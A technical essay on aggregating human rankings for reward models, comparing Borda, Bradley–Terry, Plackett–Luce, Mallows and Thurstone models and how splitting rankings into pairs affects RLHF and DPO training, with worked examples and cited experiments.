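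*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) traces the maximum likelihood approach to voting to Condorcet in the eighteenth century. He assumed that a correct ranking exists and that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with the same probability p, where p is greater than one half. If votes with cycles are excluded, this is the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p. Condorcet solved the cases of two and three candidates, and Young showed two centuries later that the general solution is Kemeny's rule. Azari Soufiani and colleagues object that a single p ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, since voters surely make more mistakes when two options are close than when one is strongly preferred.

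Computing the Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard in general (*Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*, 2024), which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A prompt with four responses has only 24 possible rankings to check, so this hardly matters in annotation. The Mallows model also yields an order without scores, which is a more serious obstacle for reward training. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, avoid this obstacle by training the language model directly on the likelihood of a Mallows-type model with a different distance.

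### The case for fitting a model

The best argument for random utility models is that they can combine comparisons even when some pairs were never compared. Suppose annotators never compare A with B, but A beats C three times in four and B beats C three times in five. The odds against C are 3 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B, so Bradley–Terry estimates the odds of A over B as 2 to 1. Unlike a win rate, a response's fitted score also depends on how its opponents did against other responses.

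A fitted model also makes its assumptions explicit, so readers can check them in a way they cannot when someone simply chooses 10, 4 and 0 points for three ranks. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that anyone who knows the noise model behind a voting rule can question it and, if it seems wrong, change it to get a better rule. For example, the odds rule above shows exactly which feature of the running profile Bradley–Terry cannot represent.

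Random utility models also provide estimates of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues derive standard errors for Bradley–Terry scores from the curvature of the loss. The more steeply the loss rises around the best score, the more precise the estimate. In the running profile, B leads A by 0.31, and their method gives this lead a standard error of about 0.79, so five annotators are clearly too few to establish which response is ahead. The calculation treats the 15 comparisons as independent, although each annotator made three of them. It also measures only sampling error. With 500 annotators in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.08 and B's lead would look secure, even though 300 of the 500 would still prefer A.

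For AI training, the most important advantage is that a reward model, which is a neural network, can compute the scores instead of treating each one as a separate parameter. A developer can fit the network's weights with the same loss and then score responses that no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues point out that sports analysts have long done something similar by predicting a new team's strength from features such as its line-up. Shared weights also link responses that nobody compared, so training can work where Ford's condition fails.

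Sun and colleagues contrast this with the classic use of Bradley–Terry in chatbot arenas, where people vote on anonymous pairs of language models. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but reward-model data sets often have only N/2. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's reward differences nevertheless converge to the true differences as comparisons accumulate. The proof requires that the true reward vary smoothly with a numerical representation of the text, and that the compared responses not differ too much in reward. When one response is far better, nearly everyone prefers it, so the data contain little information about how much better it is. The theorem also assumes that a true reward exists and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

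### Whether the assumptions hold for reward models

According to Sun and colleagues, a developer who uses the Bradley–Terry model has to assume that each response has one true utility, and that each annotator perceives this utility with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The developer must also assume that the difference between an annotator's biases toward two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for every prompt and pair. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating annotators as interchangeable.

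The prompt about basic income fits these assumptions poorly. The two annotators who object to a one-sided answer would probably object again on the next political prompt, so their "bias" is not drawn anew at random for each prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists lasting differences between annotators and cycles among the ways preference data violate Bradley–Terry. The running profile contains no cycles and every annotator in it is consistent, yet the model still fails to reproduce the majority preference between A and B.

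Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask when they fit the model. One sufficient condition is that, for a given prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one come from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋, independently of each other. The Bradley–Terry score is then

r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)].

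Conversely, whenever preference probabilities follow Bradley–Terry, some data set built in this way has the same probabilities. A developer can meet the condition by taking all the preferred responses from a good generator and all the rejected ones from a bad generator. The model then fits exactly, whatever people would think of the responses. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that annotators share a hidden scale of quality.

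Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the model is wrong, fitting it finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collects. If annotators compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, and all the pairwise shares stayed the same, the fit would reverse the order of the two responses, putting A ahead of B by about 0.31.

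A developer can check for such problems. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether comparison data fit the model, and states that the model's predictions and guarantees can't be trusted if the data don't fit. A simpler check is whether the odds of response A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Both checks need repeated judgments of the same responses. The CoVal rankings, with nearly 17 participants per prompt, would allow this in principle, but data with one annotator per comparison don't show what share of people prefer one response to another on any single prompt.

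Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate probabilities. If a developer uses it only to pick the best of several responses, any function that orders responses correctly is enough. They propose instead training a classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without seeing the other response, and using the log-odds of that prediction as the reward.

They compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using an existing reward model with added noise in place of human annotators. They then tested each new reward model by using it to select the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally selected better responses, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, so modeling the noise correctly did not guarantee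 the best reward model. All the simulated annotators shared one underlying reward, so the experiments don't show how either method handles people with different preferences.

The argument that only order matters holds when a developer picks the highest-scoring response. In RLHF, the size of the gaps between scores matters too, so training with a reward model that orders responses correctly can still shift far too much probability from one response to another.

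## When the two approaches give the same order and when they do not

In the running profile, the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model both rank B first, A second and C third. They must agree because annotators compare every pair equally often. More generally, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores if each response has its own unconstrained score, both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the best-fitting scores are finite. The orders can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others, or when a developer fits Plackett–Luce to whole rankings.

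### Why a Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda order

Let D(y) be the probability of drawing response y for a comparison, and P(y≻z) the pairwise share of y over z. The Borda score is the average share against a randomly drawn opponent,

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y≻z),

where a response drawn against itself gets half a win. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training minimizes

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P(y≻z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

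Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take the derivative with respect to the reward of one response, y. Each opponent z contributes one term for the comparisons that y wins and one for those that y loses, and together they give

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)].

At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every response, so

Σ_z D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side is the fitted model's predicted win rate for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate. For A in the running profile, both are 60%. The predicted win rate of a response with reward t is f(t) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(t − r(z)). The same function f applies to every response because all of them are compared with the same opponents in the same proportions, and f rises with t because σ does. Since f(r(y)) = Borda(y), a response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

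The proof holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, and whether annotators disagree by mistake or because they have different values. It assumes that the fit uses the actual pairwise shares and can give each response any reward, which a network with limited features may be unable to do. If a developer first replaces each share with the majority's verdict, the fit ranks responses by their number of majority wins, as the Copeland rule does.

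If several people each rank all of the same responses, the pairs taken from their rankings meet the sampling condition, because every pair appears once per annotator. For such data, the average positions that Hitzig and colleagues used in CoVal would give the same order as fitting a Bradley–Terry model separately to each prompt.

When some responses are more common than others, the theorem still holds, but the Borda score gives more weight to common opponents. In the running example, B's score minus A's is 0.5 · D(C) − 0.1, so B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. If the language model rarely produced vague answers like C, A would come first with the same five annotators.

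Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a penalty on squared rewards also preserves the order if all pairs are equally common. The penalty adds the same increasing term to f for every response and guarantees a finite solution. With unequal sampling, an equal penalty on every reward pulls the rewards of rarely sampled responses more strongly toward zero, so it can reverse the order of two responses with similar Borda scores.

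The theorem concerns rewards, but the trained policy also depends on the starting policy. Halpern and colleagues point out that, under the RLHF objective, the Borda order determines which responses gain the most probability relative to the starting policy, but not which response ends up most probable. For example, if A starts out 100 times as likely as B and β is 0.1, B's lead of 0.31 in reward multiplies its odds against A by about 20, so A is still about five times as likely.

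### From chess tournaments to language models

Ernst Zermelo's chess paper, which later writers date to either 1928 or 1929, contains the earliest known version of the result. Its English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), describes tournaments in which every player meets every other equally often, usually twice. Organizers ranked the players by games won, counting a draw as half a win. Zermelo thought this method worked very well for ranking but failed completely for broken-off tournaments, where players had played different numbers of games.

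Zermelo's remedy was the model now named after Bradley and Terry. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo proved that in a balanced tournament with a finite solution, the fitted strengths follow the same order as the total scores, so the model agreed with total scores where they already worked. For draws, Zermelo suggested doubling the data and counting each draw as one win and one loss. Glickman warns that this makes the standard errors too small, because the sample looks twice as large as it is.

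Zermelo also handled tournaments that have no finite solution, by dividing the players into groups that each have one. If everyone in one group always beats everyone in another, the ratio of the losers' strengths to the winners' goes to zero. In a balanced tournament, the resulting order still matches the Borda order. For example, if the two dissenters in the running profile had ranked B≻A≻C, C's score would fall to minus infinity, but A would stay ahead of B because it beats B 3–2. The Borda totals of 8, 7 and 0 for A, B and C give the same order.

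The result took decades to reach other fields. David and Edwards (2001) report in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that statisticians learned of Zermelo's paper only in the mid-1960s, through the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser. Lester Ford had independently derived the result in 1957. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) connected it to voting, and Halpern and colleagues credit that paper with the statement closest to the theorem above.

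Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity. They tested the theorem on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, while the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average values. Option 0.9 has the same Borda score as option 0.4, although its average value is more than twice as high.

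Later work sometimes states the theorem without its conditions. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) write that RLHF "implements Borda" and give an example of five people choosing among colors. Their profile has the same structure as the running example, with totals of 7, 6 and 2. They conclude that training would favor the color with 7 points over the majority's favorite. This follows if people compare all the colors equally often and the reward for each is free to vary, but a real data set may meet neither condition.

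### Other noise models

Some models make the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963, as Glickman recounts, that Bradley–Terry is the only such model whose maximum likelihood order always matches the order by total wins. Thurstone's model with normal errors also belongs to this class, so its order must sometimes differ from Borda's.

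Suppose that of 100 annotators, 57 rank A≻B≻C, 34 rank B≻C≻A, 6 rank C≻A≻B and 3 rank A≻C≻B. A wins 126 pairwise comparisons, B 125 and C 49, so Borda and Bradley–Terry put A first. Thurstone's model puts B first by a very small margin. Fitting either model matches predicted wins to actual ones, but Thurstone's gives more weight to pairs predicted to be lopsided, so B's 91–9 win over C counts for slightly more than under Bradley–Terry.

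These disagreements disappear if the annotators share one set of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each response's errors are independent and follow the same distribution, whether normal, Gumbel or something else, the Borda order is the order of the true average utilities under mild conditions. With enough balanced data, Borda, Bradley–Terry and a correctly specified model all give the same order. If they continue to disagree on such data, that is a sign that at least one assumption about the annotators is wrong.

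### When some pairs are missing

Suppose annotators compare A with C ten times and choose A nine times. They compare B with A ten times and choose B six times. Nobody compares B with C. A wins 13 of its 20 comparisons (65%) and B wins 6 of its 10 (60%), so a ranking by raw win rate puts A first.

Bradley–Terry puts B first. The model has two score differences to fit and only two observed shares, so it can match both exactly. B's lead over A is log(6/4), or about 0.41, and A's lead over C is log(9/1), or about 2.20.

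The fitted win rates still equal the actual ones, at 65% for A and 60% for B. The proof fails at the next step because A and B are no longer compared with the same responses. A's predicted win rate averages its chances of beating B and C, while B's depends only on its chance of beating A. No single function f converts both rewards into win rates, so the response with the lower win rate can have the higher reward.

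Which order is better depends on x, the share of people who would choose B over C. If all three pairs were equally common, A's win rate would be 65% and B's would be the average of 60% and x, so B would come first if x were above 70%. With equally common pairs, Bradley–Terry would give the same order as Borda for any value of x.

Bradley–Terry estimates x by multiplying odds. B's odds of 1.5 against A and A's odds of 9 against C imply odds of 13.5 for B against C, so x would be 93%. This is a good estimate if all three responses differ along one scale of quality. Without that assumption, but still assuming that the two samples represent the same population and everyone's ranking is consistent, at least half of the annotators must prefer both B to A and A to C, and hence B to C, so x could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

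A could therefore deserve first place. Suppose half of the population ranks B≻A≻C, 40% rank A≻C≻B and 10% rank C≻B≻A. This population would produce the observed shares, but only 50% would choose B over C. B's full win rate would be 55%, below A's 65%. B divides people in this population, and its results against A don't predict its results against C.

Bradley–Terry still seems the better default, since the raw win rate counts A's wins over a weak opponent in full, and B never met that opponent. But asking some annotators to compare B with C would be better. The same problem arises when a developer pairs one model's responses mostly with those of a much weaker model, because the first model's high win rate partly reflects the weakness of its opponent.

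### Plackett–Luce can reverse the order

Balanced data do not guarantee agreement between Borda and Plackett–Luce. Suppose 11 annotators rank A≻B≻C and 10 rank C≻B≻A:

| Response | First, second and third places | Borda points | Plackett–Luce strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 0, 10 | 22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0, 21, 0 | 21 | 0.41 |
| C | 10, 0, 11 | 20 | 0.27 |

Borda and a Bradley–Terry fit to the pairs both rank A first, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead of B by about 0.06. Plackett–Luce ranks B first, ahead of A by about 0.26 on the same scale.

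Plackett–Luce treats a ranking of three responses as two rounds of choice. In the first round, 11 annotators choose A, 10 choose C and nobody chooses B. In the second round, all 21 choose B over the remaining response. B therefore wins 21 of the 42 rounds it enters. A wins 11 of 31, because it enters the second round only for the 10 annotators who chose C first, and C wins 10 of 32. The fit accounts for the number of rivals in each round, so losing a three-way choice counts less against B than losing a two-way choice counts against A. Borda instead counts a first place as two pairwise wins.

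The reversal can also occur without a near-tie between the two groups. If a share p of annotators rank A≻B≻C and the rest rank C≻B≻A, Borda puts A first whenever p is above 50%, but Plackett–Luce does so only when p is above 60%. At exactly 60%, Plackett–Luce ties A and B at a strength of 0.4 each and gives C 0.2.

In this example, the model's poor fit gives little reason to trust the Plackett–Luce order. The model predicts that 41% of annotators will rank B first, but none do. It assigns the two rankings that people submitted a combined probability of 34%, hardly more than the 33% they would have if all six rankings were equally likely. A developer might still want B as a compromise, but that choice would rest on a judgment about what the group should get rather than on the model of how people choose.

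If the two groups are the same size, every pair of responses ties, yet Plackett–Luce still puts B first, with a strength of 0.41 against 0.29 for each of the others. Its order therefore depends on more than the pairwise shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only scoring rule that can be computed from those shares alone. Their proof compares profiles such as {A≻B≻C, C≻B≻A} and {B≻A≻C, C≻A≻B}, where each profile contains one ranking from each of two annotators. Every pair ties in both profiles, but a scoring rule reverses the order of A and B between them unless it places second place exactly halfway between first and last. A developer who keeps only the pairwise comparisons can recover the Borda order, but not the order from plurality or from 10, 4 and 0 points.

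### The noise model behind a list of points

Every positional scoring rule is itself a maximum likelihood method for some noise model, as Conitzer and Sandholm proved in work first presented in 2005. Assume that one response, w, is truly the best and that annotators rank independently. Let a ranking that places w at rank r have a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power s_r, the points for that rank. To get the probability of all the rankings together, multiply these terms, which adds their exponents:

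P(all rankings | w is best) ∝ 2^(total points of w).

The constant of proportionality is the same for every w, so the response with the most points is the most likely to be the best.

Any base above 1 would give the same winner, just as multiplying all the points by a positive factor does. What matters is the relative size of the gaps between points. Each gap is the logarithm of how much more likely the best response is to land at one rank than at the next. The following table sets the base so that the best response is four times as likely to come first as last:

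| Points | Chance that the best response ranks first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (1, 0, 0) | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 10, 3, 0 | 61% | 23% | 15% |
| 10, 4, 0 | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| Borda (2, 1, 0) | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Veto (1, 1, 0) | 44% | 44% | 11% |

A developer who makes up a list of points implicitly makes an assumption about annotators' mistakes. Veto corresponds to annotators who rank the best response second as often as first, which seems implausible if they are trying to identify it. Plurality corresponds to annotators who, when they don't rank the best response first, are as likely to rank it last as second.

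In the running profile, 10, 3 and 0 points put A first, while 10, 4 and 0 put B first. On this reading, the choice between these point lists depends on whether the best response comes second 23% or 26% of the time, which few developers could know so precisely. The five annotators' rankings are also weak evidence under either list. Under the first, they are 1.15 times as probable if A is best as if B is best, and under the second, they are 1.32 times as probable if B is best as if A is best.

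Prompts with a known best answer, such as mathematics problems, can be used to estimate the points. A noise model that treats all responses alike can make the probability of a ranking depend only on where it places the best response. The points are then the logarithms of the probabilities for each rank. If annotators put the correct answer first 60% of the time, second 30% and third 10%, rescaling the logarithms so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0 makes second place worth 0.61. The points can't be estimated this way for the prompt about basic income, because people don't agree on a best answer. Points estimated from mathematics problems might not suit it either.

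Conitzer and Sandholm also construct a noise model for recovering the full order. For three responses, they raise 3, 2 and 1 to the points that an annotator's ranking gives the truly best, second-best and worst responses, respectively. The probability of that ranking is proportional to the product of the three results. With Borda points, if A≻B≻C is correct, an annotator gives B≻A≻C with probability 25% and A≻C≻B with probability 19%. Replacing the bases 3, 2 and 1 with 4, 2 and 1 makes these two mistakes equally likely, but the Borda order is still the most likely correct order. Using Borda therefore doesn't commit a developer to one particular account of how people err.

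The theorem requires annotators to rank independently. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without this requirement, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood method for some noise model, so the label would not distinguish one rule from another. When annotators rank independently, the probabilities of separate groups of votes multiply, so if two groups each make the same response the most likely winner, the combined votes must do so too. Some familiar rules violate this condition, which is essentially the reinforcement axiom, and so are not maximum likelihood methods under any noise model with independent votes.

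Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, violates this requirement when used to pick a winner. Suppose six annotators in one group rank B≻A≻C, four rank A≻B≻C and three rank C≻A≻B. C is eliminated, and A beats B 7–6. In another group, six rank C≻A≻B, four rank A≻C≻B and three rank B≻A≻C. B is eliminated, and A beats C 7–6. Combining the groups gives A eight first places and B and C nine each, so A is eliminated first.

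A point vector can represent benefits as well as mistakes. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximizes total utility for some set of utilities exactly when it is a maximum likelihood method for some noise model. The points 10, 3 and 0 could mean that every annotator gains 10 units from a first choice, 3 from a second and nothing from a third. The totals are the same under either interpretation, so the existence of a noise model doesn't show that the group is looking for a correct answer.

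### Borda when judgments are very noisy

The Mallows model provides another justification for Borda, although its most likely central ranking is the Kemeny ranking. The top response in that ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. The probability that a response is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first.

*A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) proves that the Borda winner is the most likely to be best when the noise is high enough, extending an earlier result of Young's. If φ = 1 − ε and ε is tiny, then φ^D is approximately 1 − εD, where D is the total distance from the annotators' rankings to a possible true ranking. When we average this over all the rankings that put response A first, the other responses appear in every possible order, so their comparisons with one another contribute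 the same amount whichever response is first. Only A's pairwise wins make a difference, and their number is A's Borda total.

In the running profile, the two rankings with A first have total distances of 4 and 9, and the two with B first have 5 and 6. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is the best response is proportional to φ⁴ + φ⁹, and the probability that B is best is proportional to φ⁵ + φ⁶. The most likely ranking has A first, but the other ranking with A first puts C above B, which no annotator did, while both rankings with B first are fairly plausible. B becomes the more likely best response when φ exceeds about 0.68, which means annotators order a pair correctly less than about 59% of the time.

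The best-fitting φ for this profile is about 0.43, and at that estimated noise level A is more likely to be best. The threshold also depends on the number of annotators. With 500 annotators in the same proportions, B would be the better choice only if their pairwise judgments were correct less than about 50.1% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the noise level it requires can depend on the number of annotators and responses. For large groups, the theorem therefore supports Borda only when each pairwise judgment is barely more accurate than chance.

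Procaccia and colleagues argue that high noise is the case that matters, because any reasonable method finds the true ranking from little data when noise is low. They also found in experiments that methods designed for very high noise did well at practical noise levels. Where they could compute the exact optimum, these methods performed almost identically to it.

They also show that the best rule depends on what the developer wants to find. When noise is high and the aim is to identify the top k responses in the correct order, the optimal method is Borda for k = 1, Kemeny when k covers all the responses, and other rules for values of k in between. A developer who believes the Mallows model and has very noisy rankings could therefore use Borda to choose one response and Kemeny to put all the responses in order.

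## Splitting rankings into pairs or training on whole rankings

A developer whose annotators rank more than two responses can split each ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model, or fit the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings. The two methods can put different responses first, as in the earlier profile of 11 and 10 annotators. But if Plackett–Luce describes the annotators correctly, both methods converge on the same scores, and fitting whole rankings requires somewhat fewer rankings for the same accuracy.

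### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent

A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, but the annotator did not make that many separate judgments. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, which could turn out in about 69 billion ways if the comparisons were independent, but only 362,880 of those combinations are consistent with a ranking.

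Pairs that share a response are also correlated. In a random utility model, an annotator forms one impression of A and uses it in every comparison involving A, so an error that helps A against B also helps it against C. If A, B and C are equally good, A beats B half the time and C half the time. A comes first in a third of the rankings, but it would beat both only a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent.

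Standard errors that treat the pairs as independent are therefore too small. For K equally good responses under Plackett–Luce, the true variance of the gap between two fitted scores is (K + 1)/3 times the variance calculated assuming independence, so the standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.3 for rankings of four and 1.8 for rankings of nine.

Ouyang and colleagues put all pairs from one prompt into the same batch because the pairs overlap. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over shuffled pairs trains the reward model on each response eight times, which led to overfitting. Grouping also saves computation, because the model can score each response once and reuse the score in every pair.

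Lambert also points out that prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine responses yields six times as many pairs as a ranking of four. The usual remedy is to average the loss over the pairs from each prompt, so every prompt counts equally.

### What the whole-ranking fit gains

For the ranking A≻B≻C≻D, the split method multiplies six pairwise probabilities. Plackett–Luce multiplies three: the probability of choosing A from all four responses, B from the remaining three, and C over D. If the Plackett–Luce model is true, each of the six pairwise probabilities is correct on its own, but their product is not the probability of the ranking, because it treats dependent events as independent. Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood.

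*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that both methods find the true reward as data accumulate, assuming that annotators follow Plackett–Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the text. With n rankings, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) under either method. The whole-ranking fit has the smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, it also had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for rankings of nine than of four.

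The gain is modest in a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that K responses to one prompt are equally good and that each has its own free score. For large n, the variance of the gap between two scores is

split into pairs: 8(K + 1) / (3Kn)

whole rankings: 2(K − 1) / [(K − H)n], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

To reach the same precision, the split method needs about 6% more rankings when K is four and 14% more when K is nine. The figure never exceeds a third, however long the rankings are.

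Zhu and colleagues also show that a policy can be poor even when the estimated reward converges to the right one. In one example with four responses, the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the sample. A response that annotators rarely compared can get the highest estimate by chance. Zhu and colleagues propose lowering the estimated reward of such responses, and suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy does something similar. The problem arises whether rankings are split into pairs or used whole, and it could easily matter more than a 6% difference in efficiency.

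The comparison also changes if the rankings don't follow the Plackett–Luce model, because the two methods then generally converge to different scores. Lower variance doesn't correct scores that converge to the wrong values. Splitting complete rankings into pairs still preserves the Borda order, whatever the annotators' reasons for disagreeing.

### Which pairs a developer can keep

Developers sometimes use only part of a ranking. Tang and Feng observe that many academic studies score several responses and keep only the best and the worst. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues worked out which selections of pairs give consistent estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true strengths as rankings accumulate. They call a rule that selects pairs by their positions in the ranking a "breaking".

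Suppose A, B and C have true strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and annotators follow Plackett–Luce exactly. With unlimited rankings, the selected pairs would show these odds:

| Pairs kept | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| First place against each lower place | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Neighboring places only | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| First place against last place only | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8.00 |

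The first two selections recover the true odds. Neighbors in a ranking tend to have made similar impressions on the annotator, so keeping only neighbors makes the responses look more alike than they are. Keeping only the best and the worst makes them look more different than they are, because it selects cases where the two impressions were far apart. The three responses keep their order here, but A's reward would exceed C's by 2.1 instead of 1.4.

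Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that their estimator is consistent if a developer keeps all pairs, only the pairs that compare each of the top k responses with everything ranked below it, or only the pairs among the bottom k. Keeping only pairs of adjacent responses makes it inconsistent unless all responses are equally strong. The estimator uses a random walk that moves from a response to those that beat it, and a response's estimated strength is the share of time the walk spends there.

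They tested this estimator on artificial rankings of 10 items and on human rankings of 10 kinds of sushi. On the artificial data, using all pairs did about as well as an iterative Plackett–Luce fit and ran much faster, while using only pairs of neighbors did worst. On the sushi data, the Plackett–Luce fit did best, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method, because they took the Plackett–Luce fit to all 5,000 rankings as the truth. They attribute the difference between the two sets of results mainly to the model's poor fit to the sushi rankings.

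Their results concern the random-walk estimator. For estimators that maximize a likelihood, as reward training does, Khetan and Oh (2016) warn that treating the pairs from a ranking as independent can give inconsistent estimates, and they correct this by weighting pairs unequally. In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) show that estimates under Plackett–Luce are consistent exactly when each position's comparisons with all lower positions have equal weight, though different positions can have different weights. A developer could therefore count each comparison with the first-place response twice and still recover the true strengths.

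With normal errors, by contrast, Zhao and Xia prove that the only consistent choice is to keep every pair and weight them all equally, so comparing only the best response with each of the others would give wrong scores. Splitting rankings into all pairs is consistent under both noise models if the developer uses the matching formula for pairwise probabilities, and the two formulas usually give very similar results on pairs. This is a good reason to keep all pairs when the distribution of annotators' errors is unknown.

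### Tests on language models

Two studies compare the methods on language models, but both use rankings from a reward model called Skywork rather than from people. Skywork scores each response separately, and the researchers sort the responses by score. Because every ranking comes from one evaluator using one scale, these experiments cannot show how the methods handle disagreement between people.

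Tang and Feng compared two models of how someone picks the best few responses from a set. In the multinomial logit model, a truncated form of Plackett–Luce, the annotator picks a favorite, then the next best, and leaves the rest unordered. In the Mallows-type model, only a response's rank affects its chance of being picked. If the dispersion parameter φ is 0.5, the best of five responses has a 52% chance of being picked first and the second-best 26%, with the chance halving at each rank, however close the responses are in quality.

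The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method. The table shows the trained models' win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts. Another language model judged the answers. "Top two" means that the training data identified the best and second-best of five responses.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
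|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-type, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-type, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The second and third rows use the same feedback. A top-two ranking of five implies seven pairs, and these are a consistent selection under Plackett–Luce. The theory predicts that splitting loses only a little precision, so lost information probably doesn't explain the nine-point gap. One possible cause is overfitting of the kind Ouyang and colleagues saw with shuffled pairs.

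Before adjustment for length, the Mallows-type loss on pairs did slightly better than multinomial logit on top-two rankings, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the form of the feedback. After adjustment, the best method in the table led ordinary DPO by less than one point on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that longer answers account for much of its unadjusted lead.

Longer rankings helped little. With the Mallows-type loss and five responses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 51.2% when the data identified only the best response, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full ranking, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and may add noise. The case for short rankings would be stronger with human annotators, who must also spend time on each extra place. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to have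 people compare no more than seven options, while InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They collected five responses to each prompt from generators of different strength, including a deliberately weak one, and ranked the responses with Skywork. They discarded prompts where any two scores were less than 0.5 apart, which left 2,279 of 3,854 complete rankings. The data therefore exclude the close calls on which human annotators would be most likely to disagree.

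They trained language models for the same number of steps with DPO on pairs, the Plackett–Luce version of DPO, and several new losses. To test each model, they ordered five held-out responses by their length-adjusted probability under the model and compared this order with Skywork's. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | DPO on pairs | Plackett–Luce DPO | Best new loss |
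|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

Training on whole rankings improved the correlation at every model size, but by only 0.005 to 0.014. At 1.5 billion parameters, the difference was about as large as the standard error. Changing the loss had a much larger effect, although a higher correlation did not always come with a more accurate first choice. At 7 billion parameters, the new loss with the highest correlation identified the response Skywork ranked first 28.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for Plackett–Luce DPO.

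### Fixed rank weights inside a learned loss

The new losses bring back fixed points for ranks. For a ranking of k responses, with rᵢ as the reward of the response in place i, the version that did best on the smallest model minimizes

Σᵢ ρᵢ · [exp(−rᵢ) + Σ_{j>i} qᵢⱼ · rⱼ].

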